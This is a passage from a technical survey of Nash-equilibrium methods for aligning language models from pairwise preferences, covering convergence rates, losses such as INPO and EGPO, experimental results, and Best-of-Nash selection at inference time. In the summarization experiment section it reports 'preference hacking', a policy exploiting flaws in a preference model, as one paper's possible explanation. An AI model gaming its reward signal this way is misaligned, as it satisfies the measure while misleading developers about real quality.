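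Making τ smaller reduces the bias but slows training. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, show that penalized mirror descent with τ proportional to ε reaches a duality gap of ε after roughly 1/ε² updates, so a gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many updates.

One experiment compared several training methods on a game in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time and a beats c 80% of the time. The Nash policy plays a, b and c with probabilities 0.364, 0.273 and 0.364. Three methods without a fixed penalty (iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO) circled away from this policy. INPO, which keeps the penalty, settled at a different point, leaving a constant gap.

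### Playing against the next policy

Plain mirror descent spirals outward because each update responds to the current policy, which the update itself then changes. Suppose we could measure win probabilities against the policy that the update is about to produce:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_{t+1}) ).

This update, known as the proximal point method, spirals inward in a cyclic game for any step size η. But π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the formula, so we can't compute it directly. The formula is also the condition for a regularized Nash policy with reference policy π_t and penalty weight 1/η, so each step requires solving a whole penalized game.

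Most remedies approximate this step. Optimistic methods predict the next opponent from the last two, and extragradient methods take a trial step to estimate it. Methods with a moving reference policy solve the penalized game in an inner loop.

### Optimistic updates

The optimistic update assumes that win probabilities will change by as much as they did last time. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one,

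log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η · [ 2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1}) ].

In a game where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, the Nash policy gives each response probability 1/3. Both trajectories below start from (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and use η = 1. The first optimistic update counts the current win probabilities twice and subtracts nothing, because there is no earlier round.

| Updates | Plain: A, B, C | KL divergence from Nash policy | Optimistic: A, B, C | KL divergence from Nash policy |
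|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.057 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.22, 0.24, 0.54 | 0.089 | 0.23, 0.32, 0.46 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.22, 0.59, 0.19 | 0.137 | 0.35, 0.41, 0.24 | 0.023 |
| 30 | 0.65, 0.17, 0.19 | 0.202 | 0.37, 0.26, 0.36 | 0.013 |

Both policies favor A, then C, then B, then A again, but the plain policy's swings grow each time. At the start, the best opponent wins 60% of the time. After 30 updates, it wins 69% of the time against the plain policy and just under 55% against the optimistic one. Near the equilibrium, each plain update increases the policy's distance from it by 2.6%, and each optimistic update reduces that distance by 2.9%.

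Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, apply this idea to language models in a method called Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). They prove that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates, compared with 1/√T for plain mirror descent, so cutting the gap tenfold takes ten times as many updates instead of a hundred times. The constant in the bound grows with the largest possible divergence from the starting policy. For a language model, this divergence is the negative log probability of the starting model's least likely response, which can easily be in the thousands.

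The theorem covers the average of all past policies, but ONPO outputs the last one, as is usual in language model training. Zhang and colleagues also argue that ONPO needs no penalty for distance from μ because each update already stays near the previous policy. That argument is weak because many small steps in the same direction can still move a policy far from μ.

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* analyzes the same idealized update under its older name, optimistic multiplicative weights. It proves that the last policy converges linearly, meaning that after an initial period, its divergence from a Nash policy of the original game shrinks by at least a constant fraction per update. The result requires the step size times the largest amount by which a preference probability exceeds one half to be below 1/2 (it is 0.4 in the example above).

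The theorem also requires a Nash policy that gives every response a positive probability. Every response must then win exactly half the time against that policy, so the condition fails if even one response loses to all the others. With an even number of responses, the condition holds only by coincidence. A language model can produce nonsense that loses to any sensible answer, so the theorem doesn't apply to its full set of responses.

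Even where it applies, the guaranteed speed scales with the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With 1,000 responses, that probability is at most 0.001, so its cube is at most one billionth. The paper notes that its bounds are not tight, but no convergence rate can hold for every game. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the last policy of this algorithm can converge arbitrarily slowly.

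### Extragradient updates

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, keep the penalty and look for the next opponent by taking a trial step. Up to normalizing constants, each update has two parts:

log π_trial(y) = (1 − ητ) · log π_t(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ π_t)

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) · log π_t(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ π_trial).

The first line is an ordinary step of penalized online mirror descent, which produces a trial policy. The algorithm then goes back to π_t and steps again, using win probabilities against the trial policy. The last policy converges to the regularized Nash policy, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to (1 − ητ)^T.

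EGPO has an advantage over online mirror descent when the penalty is weak, because its step size doesn't have to shrink with τ. With τ = 0.01 and η = 0.25, EGPO's error halves about every 280 updates at its convergence rate, compared with about every 1,700 for online mirror descent under the guarantee in the previous section. With τ = 0.1, the figures are 27 and 18, so the rates are similar. EGPO can reach a gap of ε in the original game after roughly 1/ε updates if τ is set in proportion to ε.

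These rates assume exact win probabilities. Zhou and colleagues prove that with noisy estimates, EGPO converges at the same rate but only to within an error proportional to σ²/(ητ²), where σ² measures the noise. Reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 at the same step size makes that term a hundred times larger. A developer who weakens the penalty to get closer to the exact equilibrium therefore needs many more comparisons per update.

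EGPO also avoids a problem with how developers implement the other methods. Each ONPO update is supposed to find the policy that minimizes a loss, but in practice a developer takes only a few gradient steps toward that minimum, and the errors can build up across updates. Zhou and colleagues show that each half of an EGPO update equals a single gradient step on a suitable loss. However, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this equivalence requires response pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses, nearly all of which would be gibberish for a language model.

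A method's implementation can matter more than its convergence rate. *Unregularized Linear Convergence* reports tests on artificial games with 10 responses, using a table as the policy, and with 100 responses, using a neural network. Optimistic multiplicative weights converged linearly with the table and beat the other methods with the neural network. ONPO, which has the same idealized update, failed to converge when the researchers used ten gradient steps for each inner minimization. The methods with inner minimization also took 3 to 10 times as long to run.

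### Moving the reference policy

Another approach solves a penalized game, makes its solution the new reference policy, and repeats. Each round is one proximal point step. In the game with A, B and C, when the policy is near the equilibrium, a round with τ = 0.1 removes about 60% of the remaining distance to it, though solving the round takes many smaller updates.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) and COMAL (the Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm) both use this approach. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* lists Magnetic Preference Optimization among methods for the regularized equilibrium, which is accurate only for its individual rounds. Liu and colleagues explain that the proof that Magnetic Preference Optimization converges to the exact equilibrium requires an exact solution in every round, while their proof for COMAL allows approximate ones.

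COMAL's policies provably converge to an exact equilibrium, and their divergence from the original game's Nash policy never increases from one round to the next, whatever the value of τ. Within a round, each mirror descent update shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − ητ/2. With τ = 0.1 and the largest step size the theorem permits, halving the error takes about 70 updates. The convergence proof again assumes a Nash policy that gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce.

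Tiapkin and colleagues use a moving reference for a different purpose. Their method, Nash Prox, keeps the original penalty and aims for the regularized Nash policy, but adds a second penalty, with weight τ′, for distance from the previous round's policy π_k. The ideal update is

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ μ(y)^(τ/(τ+τ′)) · π_k(y)^(τ′/(τ+τ′)) · exp( P(y ≻ π_{k+1}) / (τ + τ′) ).

The second penalty is meant for neural networks, where a policy's parameters are shared across responses. In that setting, Tiapkin and colleagues' proof that plain self-play converges requires the first penalty to be strong enough. Adding the second penalty, with strength τ′, makes each round's game easier to solve without changing the final target. The divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ/(2τ′) per round, up to an error from solving each round approximately. With their experimental setting of τ′ = 10τ, halving the divergence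 takes about 14 rounds.

The guarantee accounts for how much sampling is needed. Across many prompts, and under technical assumptions about the network, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ comparisons, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many. In practice, Nash Prox replaces the rounds with a slowly updated copy of the model, whose parameters are a moving average of the current model's parameters.

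### Turning an average into a last policy

Cai and colleagues offer a more general route to last-iterate convergence. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background but plays the running average of the policies it produces. Because the win probability is linear in the opponent's policy, a player who observes win probabilities against the opponent's average can work out what they would have been against the latest policy. If ū_t is the observed set of win probabilities and u_k the recovered set from round k, then

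u_t = t · ū_t − (u_1 + … + u_{t−1}).

The background algorithm gets the same information as before, so its average converges at the same rate, and this average is now the policy played. Combining this with optimistic multiplicative weights gives an error proportional to log(d)/T for d possible responses.

The reduction covers the preference game without a penalty, which meets the linearity condition, but not the regularized game, because the KL penalty is not linear. The reduction also doesn't help much with language models, because it still requires averaging old policies. Multiplying ū_t by t also multiplies any estimation error by t. For responses of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the theorem's bound is about 23,000/T, so guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take about 230,000 updates.

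| Method | Target equilibrium | Guaranteed rate | Policy that converges | Extra cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mirror descent | exact | gap ∝ 1/√T | average | none |
| ONPO | exact | gap ∝ 1/T | average | a second fit to the same comparisons |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | exact, if some Nash policy uses every response | linear after an initial period | last | a second gradient step |
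| EGPO | regularized | error ∝ (1 − ητ)^T | last | a second gradient step and win probabilities against the trial policy |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | exact, through a series of regularized games | about 1/ε² updates for a gap of ε, as *Unregularized Linear Convergence* lists it | last | an inner loop in each round |
| COMAL | exact, if some Nash policy uses every response | eventual convergence; linear within each round | last | an inner loop in each round |
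| Nash Prox | regularized | error ∝ (1 + τ/(2τ′))^(−k) after k rounds | last | a slowly updated copy of the model |
| Average-to-last reduction | exact | error ∝ log(d)/T | last, which is a running average | averaging all past policies |

### Results on language models

Tiapkin and colleagues tested Nash Prox on Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations, then trained it with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma preference model. A separate 27-billion-parameter Gemma model judged the results on new prompts. Nash Prox won 94.3% of the time against the fine-tuned starting model, 56.3% against Online IPO and 53.4% against Online DPO, with margins of error of 1.7 percentage points or less at 99.9% confidence.

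The second penalty is the main difference from Online IPO, so the 56.3% against Online IPO is reasonable evidence that the penalty helps. But Online DPO also beat Online IPO, 52.8% to 47.2%, even though it isn't designed to solve the preference game and diverged in the paper's artificial game. Converging to the equilibrium therefore can't be the only thing that determined which model the judge preferred. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours with the existing code.

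Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from UltraFeedback. COMAL ran for 18 iterations, updating its reference policy every six, and took around 100 hours on eight GPUs, about the same as the other iterative methods. The table shows COMAL's win rates according to the preference model used in training, and every method's scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks judged by GPT-4.

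| Method | COMAL's win rate against it (Llama / Qwen) | AlpacaEval (Llama / Qwen) | Arena-Hard (Llama / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% / 79.5% | 48.6 / 34.8 | 33.0 / 54.3 |
| INPO | 64.2% / 57.9% | 51.6 / 39.8 | 41.0 / 62.2 |
| Iterative IPO | 60.3% / 56.9% | 50.6 / 42.9 | 43.8 / 64.5 |
| COMAL | – | 53.5 / 42.2 | 41.3 / 63.0 |

COMAL won every direct comparison judged by the preference model used in training. With GPT-4 as the judge, it beat INPO by 0.3 to 2.4 points on all four scores, but iterative IPO beat it on three. Iterative IPO is one of the methods that diverged in the three-response game.

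The methods in the Llama comparison also differ in more than the reference policy. INPO and iterative IPO deteriorated after six iterations, so Liu and colleagues compared the six-iteration versions of both with COMAL's final version. They also strengthened COMAL's penalty fiftyfold after its first round. The Qwen runs used the same penalty weight throughout for all methods, which makes the 56.9% and 57.9% figures more trustworthy.

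This experiment also could not test how well COMAL handles cycles among responses. Its preference model averages the win probabilities of two Bradley-Terry models with equal weight. Under this average, one response beats another more than half the time exactly when the sum of its two scores is higher, so the majority preference follows a ranking and has no cycles. The exact Nash policy always returns the response with the highest total score and gives every other response zero probability, so the assumption behind COMAL's convergence theorem fails here too.

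### Whether faster rates helped

Some of the methods with better guarantees produced better models, but none of these experiments shows that the convergence rate was the reason. Zhang and colleagues report that ONPO achieved relative improvements over the strongest baseline on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 21.2% with a Mistral model and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B. ONPO's closest predecessor, INPO, has a penalty that keeps the model close to the reference policy and doesn't use a forecast, so comparing the two methods doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Zhou and colleagues report that EGPO beat its baselines after the same number of passes through the data, but each EGPO update takes two steps, so equal passes may not mean equal computation.

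Another reason for doubt is that the experiments run for few rounds. The convergence rates describe behavior over hundreds or thousands of accurate updates, but INPO's original experiments stopped at three iterations, and COMAL's 18 were unusually many. Over so few rounds, a method's stability probably matters more than its asymptotic rate. The results for Nash Prox against Online IPO, and the deterioration of INPO and iterative IPO on Llama, are consistent with this.

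## Training a language model: policy gradients and pairwise losses

To apply these updates to a language model, researchers have to turn them into changes to the network's weights, using only a few sampled responses. Some estimate the policy gradient, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises the win probability fastest. Others convert the ideal update into a loss over pairs of responses and minimize it much as in supervised learning.

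### The gradient of a win probability

Write θ for the weights and π_θ for the resulting policy, and hold the opponent π′ fixed. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on θ, the penalized win probability is

Σ π_θ(y) · [ P(y ≻ π′) − τ · log( π_θ(y) / μ(y) ) ].

Nobody can compute this sum over all responses, or its derivative. But the derivative of π_θ(y) equals π_θ(y) times the derivative of log π_θ(y), which turns the sum into an average over responses that the model generates:

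gradient = average over y from π_θ of ∇log π_θ(y) · [ P(y ≻ π′) − τ · log( π_θ(y) / μ(y) ) ].

The logarithm inside the bracket also depends on θ, but its derivative averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. Statisticians call ∇log π_θ(y) the score function, which is unrelated to a reward model's scores. Moving the weights in its direction makes y more likely. The bracket sets how far to move, and a negative bracket reverses the direction.

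A single opponent response y′ gives an unbiased estimate of P(y ≻ π′), and Munos and colleagues build Nash-MD-PG on this. At each step the algorithm draws a prompt, then a response y from the current policy and a response y′ from the opponent, which is a mixture of the current policy and μ. It then moves the weights along

∇log π_θ(y) · [ P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ · log( π_θ(y) / μ(y) ) ].

Subtracting the baseline of 1/2 doesn't change the average estimate, again because ∇log π_θ(y) averages to zero, but it makes the individual estimates less noisy. Suppose a model answers A or B with probability 0.5 each, and A beats the opponent 60% of the time and B 40%. Let a single weight control the log-odds of A, so that the score function is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and ignore the penalty. Without the baseline, a sample of A gives an estimate of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and a sample of B gives −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.20.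 The average, 0.05, is right, but half the samples have the wrong sign. With the baseline, both samples give exactly 0.05. Real training is noisier because y′ is random too. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network to predict the average reward, but here 1/2 is a reasonable guess without one, since any policy beats itself half the time.

The penalty weakens the update toward a response as the response becomes more likely than it was under the reference policy μ. With the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, a response that beats its rival with probability 0.7 stops becoming more likely when its log ratio reaches 0.2/0.008 = 25. For a summary of 50 tokens, each token would then be about 1.65 times as likely as under μ, so the model can move far from μ.

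The gradient calculation has to treat the opponent as fixed, even in self-play, where the opponent is the current policy. If the gradient also passed through the opponent, it would always be zero, because a policy's win probability against itself is one half whatever its weights.

Nash-MD's exact update penalizes distance from the mixture, whereas this formula penalizes distance from μ. Munos and colleagues show that the difference doesn't matter for a single step, because at the current policy the gradient of KL(π_θ, mixture) is β times the gradient of KL(π_θ, μ), where β is the share of μ in the mixture. In the exact algorithm β must equal ητ, but the neural version lets developers tune β and τ separately.

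Developers can also skip the preference model if people can compare y and y′ as soon as the language model has written them. P(y ≻ y′) is then replaced by 1 if the person prefers y and 0 if they prefer y′. The gradient is still right on average and has none of the preference model's errors, but training has to wait for people at every step.

### Choosing the opponent

Nash-MD-PG generates y′ from the token-by-token mixture described earlier. The mixture weights the current model's log-probabilities by 1 − β and the reference model's by β, then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one.

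This opponent differs from the true mixture of whole responses because of the rescaling. The true mixture divides the weight of every response by the same constant. The token-level version divides by a separate constant at each step, which is 1 where the two models agree and smaller where they disagree. Dividing by a smaller number raises the probability, so the opponent generates too many responses that pass through points of disagreement. This is why B came up half the time instead of 17% of the time in the earlier example with two openings. The error should be small early in training, while the current model is still close to μ. Running two models for every token is also slow, and Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their comparison because they considered this its main bottleneck.

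Nash-EMA-PG uses a different opponent, a network whose weights are an exponential moving average of the learner's past weights:

θ̄_t = (1 − β) · θ_t + β · θ̄_{t−1}.

With β = 0.999, the opponent reflects roughly the last thousand updates. Munos and colleagues intend this averaging as a version of fictitious play that takes little compute, though averaging weights only approximates averaging policies.

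The two algorithms are the same when β is 0 or 1. With β = 0, both are plain self-play. With β = 1, the opponent remains the starting model throughout, and the policy learns a best response to it.

### A win rate as the reward

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduces Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which compares each response with several others from the same policy. A response's reward is its average probability of beating the others. If it beats three others with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its reward is 0.6. Because preferences are antisymmetric, the rewards in a group average one half, the same value as the baseline in Nash-MD-PG.

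Developers can use these rewards with almost any algorithm built for a reward model. Unlike a fixed reward model's score, the reward for a given response falls as the policy learns to write responses that beat it. The paper also proves that training one policy against itself is enough, whereas the traditional technique trains two policies against each other. Averaging over several opposing responses reduces the noise from any single y′ but requires more comparisons.

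*REBEL* (2024) combines SPO with regression. Its algorithm fits the change in two responses' relative log-probability to the difference in their win rates, so it needs no explicit policy gradient.

### From mirror descent to a loss on pairs

INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization) also uses regression, and its loss follows from the online mirror descent update for the penalized game. With its constant written out, that update is

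log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) · log π_t(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z.

Computing Z requires a sum over all responses. But Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it disappears if we subtract the equation for one response from the equation for another. For any candidate policy π, define

f(y) = log π(y) − (1 − ητ) · log π_t(y) − ητ · log μ(y).

The ideal update then satisfies, for every pair of responses,

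f(y) − f(y′) = η · [ P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t) ].

A developer could train the new policy by minimizing the average, over pairs drawn from π_t, of the squared difference between the two sides. Only the ideal update brings this loss to zero. If all the differences match, log π matches the target up to a constant, and the constant must be zero because both policies' probabilities sum to one.

The right side still contains win probabilities against a whole policy, and estimating each one takes many comparisons. INPO avoids this with a fixed number. Draw y and y′ independently from π_t, compare them once, call the winner y_w and the loser y_l, and minimize the average of

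[ f(y_w) − f(y_l) − η/2 ]².

To see that this loss has the same minimum, expand both squares. Each contains the average of [ f(y) − f(y′) ]² and a constant that doesn't depend on π, so only the cross terms could differ. In the first loss, the cross term is

−2η · average of [ f(y) − f(y′) ] · [ P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t) ] = −4η · average of f(y) · [ P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ].

This step uses the independence of y and y′, and the fact that P(y ≻ π_t) averages one half over responses from π_t. In the second loss, f(y_w) − f(y_l) equals f(y) − f(y′) if y wins and the negative of that if y loses. Averaging over the outcome gives a cross term of

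−η · average of [ 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1 ] · [ f(y) − f(y′) ] = −4η · average of f(y) · [ P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ].

The cross terms are equal, so the two losses differ only by a constant. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this argument for games with more than two players. Some papers write the fixed number as 1/(2η), which is equivalent if η is the inverse of the step size.

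Each round of this training fits only average win rates, as the exact updates do. In the three-response example, people prefer y2 to y1 61.7% of the time. If each response starts with probability 1/3 and η = 1, that comparison alone would lower the log-odds of y1 against y2 by 0.117. The minimizer instead raises them by 0.05, because y1 does so well against y3. The cycle in the preferences affects the policy from one round to the next.

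The proof also requires both responses to be independent draws from the current policy, but in practice they often aren't. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, for example, runs INPO by sampling eight responses to each prompt and keeping the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest differences in reward. This filtering may well help the model learn, but the minimum of the loss is then no longer exactly the mirror descent update.

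### Other losses in the same family

If the step size is 1/τ, the weight on π_t in INPO's loss becomes zero and the target becomes 1/(2τ), which gives the loss of IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), originally a method for fixed datasets. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) introduces online IPO, in which the current policy writes both responses and a preference model labels them, and shows that minimizing the loss on such data amounts to self-play toward the equilibrium. At the current weights, the average gradient of the online IPO loss is −4/τ times the self-play policy gradient, so gradient descent on the loss follows the self-play policy gradient. Tiapkin and colleagues add that the two gradients are also proportional for every sampled pair if each response serves as the other's baseline.

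So a regression loss and a policy gradient can be the same algorithm. INPO differs from online IPO mainly because it replaces π_t only after a whole round of gradient steps. The same 2024 paper proposes IPO-MD, which keeps the IPO loss but draws the responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does for its opponent's responses.

SPPO also stands for Self-Play Preference Optimization. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, the current policy π_t generates K responses, and a preference model estimates each one's win rate against π_t. Training then fits log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) to η(win rate − 1/2) for each response separately. This drops the penalty for distance from μ. It also replaces log Z with η/2, which is accurate if η is small, because win probabilities against π_t average one half.

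*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) uses a contrastive loss instead of a squared one. In the comparison of methods by Wu and colleagues, it has the same form as the loss of DPO (direct preference optimization), with the current policy in place of μ. Up to a scaling factor inside the logistic function σ, the loss is

−log σ( log( π(y_w)/π_t(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/π_t(y_l) ) ).

If the preference model always picks the same winner, this loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, whereas a squared loss starts to rise once the gap exceeds a finite target.

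### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues published the first results for Nash-MD-PG on a language model. They started with a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries and trained it to summarize Reddit posts. This training ran for 10,000 steps against a preference model they had trained on human comparisons. As a baseline, they trained the same starting model against the matching reward model. Google's PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each matchup, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

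| Share of μ in the opponent (β) | Win rate against reward-trained baseline | Against self-play | Against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | – | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% | 96.5% |
| 1 (best response to μ) | 14.8% | 21.1% | 94.3% |

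The model trained with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others in the full comparison. The Nash-EMA-PG models did worse. The final policy beat the reward-trained baseline 46.8% of the time with β = 0.999 and 32.0% of the time with β = 0.9995. Munos and colleagues suggest that averaged weights may be a poor substitute for a mixture of policies.

They explain best response's poor performance as possible "preference hacking", in which the policy exploited flaws in the preference model while learning to beat one fixed opponent. Their other results don't fit this explanation very well. Measured by the penalized preference that training was supposed to maximize, best response beat the starting model 93.3% of the time and self-play beat it 98.1%, even though best response was trained only to beat that model. A policy that had exploited the preference model should have scored highly on this measure. A simpler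 possibility is that the opponent was too weak. When nearly every summary beats it, the win probabilities are all close to one and contain little information about which summary is better.

The evidence for β = 0.125 in particular is also weaker than it looks. As β rises, the win rate against the baseline falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then climbs to 56.1%, and these changes are larger than the judging error. The table reports only one model per setting, so some of the 59.8% may be due to luck in training. It is much clearer that a large share of μ hurts performance.

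Munos and colleagues say they didn't intend the experiment to show that any method is superior. The reward-trained baseline learned from a different, slightly less accurate model, and they used the same learning rate and number of steps for all the Nash methods without much tuning. They note that the study that introduced online IPO tuned each algorithm separately and got somewhat different results. The experiment did show that a preference model can train a language model directly, since every version beat the starting model more than 94% of the time.

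### Results from 2025 and 2026

Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO) trains a policy against several opponents instead of one. Wu and colleagues, who presented it at ICLR 2026, argue that training against one opponent at a time makes a policy oscillate and that a population of opponents represents varied preferences better. In their idealized update, a response gains probability according to its average win probability against all the opponents.

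Adding players doesn't change the equilibrium policy if every player uses the same preference model and penalty and all play the same policy at equilibrium. That policy must be the best reply to itself, which is also the definition of the regularized Nash policy for two players. Any benefit from the extra players must therefore come from how the policy changes during training.

The practical version, TD-MNPO, takes its opponents from earlier rounds of training. Its loss resembles INPO's, but f(y) subtracts a weighted sum of log-probabilities under several past policies. The preference model compares only responses from the current policy, so the older policies constrain the new one but contribute no responses to the comparisons. A second version, HT-MNPO, trains several policies at once, each with its own reward model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no convergence guarantee, because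 the players' payoffs no longer sum to a constant.

The experiments trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. Results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are win rates in percent, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
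| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |
| HT-MNPO, policy with the Athene reward model | 59.64 | 51.17 | 7.07 |

TD-MNPO led INPO by 4.2 points on Arena-Hard and 1.2 on AlpacaEval. The table doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs. *Efficient Exploration* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 points on Arena-Hard across three INPO training runs of a different model. If the variation here is similar, the Arena-Hard lead is probably real, but the AlpacaEval lead could easily be due to chance.

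The paper's claims about reasoning have weaker support. TD-MNPO raised the average on seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense from 70.28 to 71.08, but nearly all of the gain came from one test, GPQA. On AIME-24, a mathematics competition, it solved one of the 30 problems and the baselines solved none. Wu and colleagues present this result, a score of 3.33%, as a sign of superior ability.

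*Efficient Exploration* tests INPO more carefully, with three training runs for each setting. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, each on 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They compared INPO with XPO, a version of online DPO that deliberately explores, and with their own method, DENPO. DENPO uses a loss like INPO's, plus a term that raises the likelihood of the model's own recent responses, which keeps each new policy close to the last. It also uses an approximate adversary to choose responses that expose what the policy hasn't yet learned. The table gives mean results, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

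| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.8 | 36.4 | 6.64 |
| XPO | 47.1 | 45.3 | 6.91 |
| INPO, default step size | 53.7 | 50.8 | 6.99 |
| INPO, eight times the step size | 30.2 | 17.7 | 5.38 |
| DENPO, default step size | 52.0 | 50.7 | 6.93 |
| DENPO, eight times the step size | 58.3 | 55.1 | 7.04 |

At the default step size, the two Nash methods performed about equally well. At the largest step size, eight times the default, INPO scored below the base model on every benchmark, while DENPO had its best results. Those runs also used a quarter of the default penalty weight, so the step size may not be the only reason INPO did worse. Doubling the step size without changing the penalty weight lowered INPO's Arena-Hard score by only 2.3 points, which is close to the variation between runs.

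Even the default step size is far larger than the theory allows. It is η = 1/0.0075, or about 133, with τ = 0.0025. At that τ, online mirror descent is guaranteed to converge only for steps up to about 0.01. INPO's loss sets a target gap of η/2 = 67 between the log-probabilities of winner and loser, but a single pass over the data at a low learning rate presumably stops well short of it. The number of gradient steps, which doesn't appear in the idealized update, may therefore do more than η to limit how far the policy moves.

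Reward models supplied the training comparisons in both experiments, so the results, like COMAL's, don't show how the methods handle cyclic preferences. Tiapkin and colleagues trained with a pairwise judge instead. In their experiment, online IPO beat the fine-tuned starting model 93.6% of the time and online DPO 93.3%, so using a loss designed for a preference game made almost no difference to the improvement.

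## The case for selection: computing an equilibrium when the prompt arrives

The updates behind these training methods are exact only for a table with one entry per response, and a language model has far too many possible responses for such a table. Selection uses a table that covers only a few dozen responses. When a prompt arrives, a program samples these responses from the unchanged model, runs the preference model on pairs of them, and computes the equilibrium among them. Hosseini and colleagues propose two algorithms that do this, Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent.

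### Why leave the model unchanged

Hosseini and colleagues begin their case for selection by naming GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as models that outsiders can't fine-tune because they have no access to the parameters. Even for developers who have the parameters, preference training takes a lot of compute and human data and is often unstable. Selection still needs a preference model, but the same one can serve several language models.

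Hosseini and colleagues also argue that most earlier inference-time methods assumed a scalar reward. Best-of-N is the standard example, and it inherits the Bradley-Terry model's errors. Selection by pairwise comparison is older than their paper, whose new contribution is to aim for an equilibrium. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) lists several earlier systems, including LLM-Blender (2023), whose developers trained a pairwise ranker, PairRM, to choose among the outputs of different language models. PairRM is one of the two preference models that Hosseini and colleagues use.

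Their experiments use open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the argument from access is about what selection makes possible. They didn't measure how much selection improves a model like GPT-5.4.

### Best-of-Nash

Best-of-Nash draws N responses from the reference policy μ and runs the preference model once on each pair. This fills an N-by-N table of win probabilities, with one half on the diagonal. A standard solver then finds the probabilities π(y_j) that

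maximize v, subject to Σ_j π(y_j) · P(y_j ≻ y_i) ≥ v for every sampled response y_i.

Each constraint covers one possible opponent, so v is the policy's win probability against its strongest opponent in the sample. This is a linear program because every constraint is a weighted sum of the unknown probabilities. The game is symmetric, so the best v is always one half, and the useful output is π. The selection method then draws one response from π and returns it.

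If one sampled response beats all the others, π gives it probability 1. If the sample contains the three responses from the earlier example, π is the Nash policy computed there, (0.383, 0.383, 0.233).

The linear program has no penalty for distance from the reference policy μ, so μ affects the result only through the sample. Once a response is in the sample, its probability under μ no longer matters. If y1 appears 40 times among 64 samples and y3 appears once, the copies of y1 still have a total probability of 0.383.

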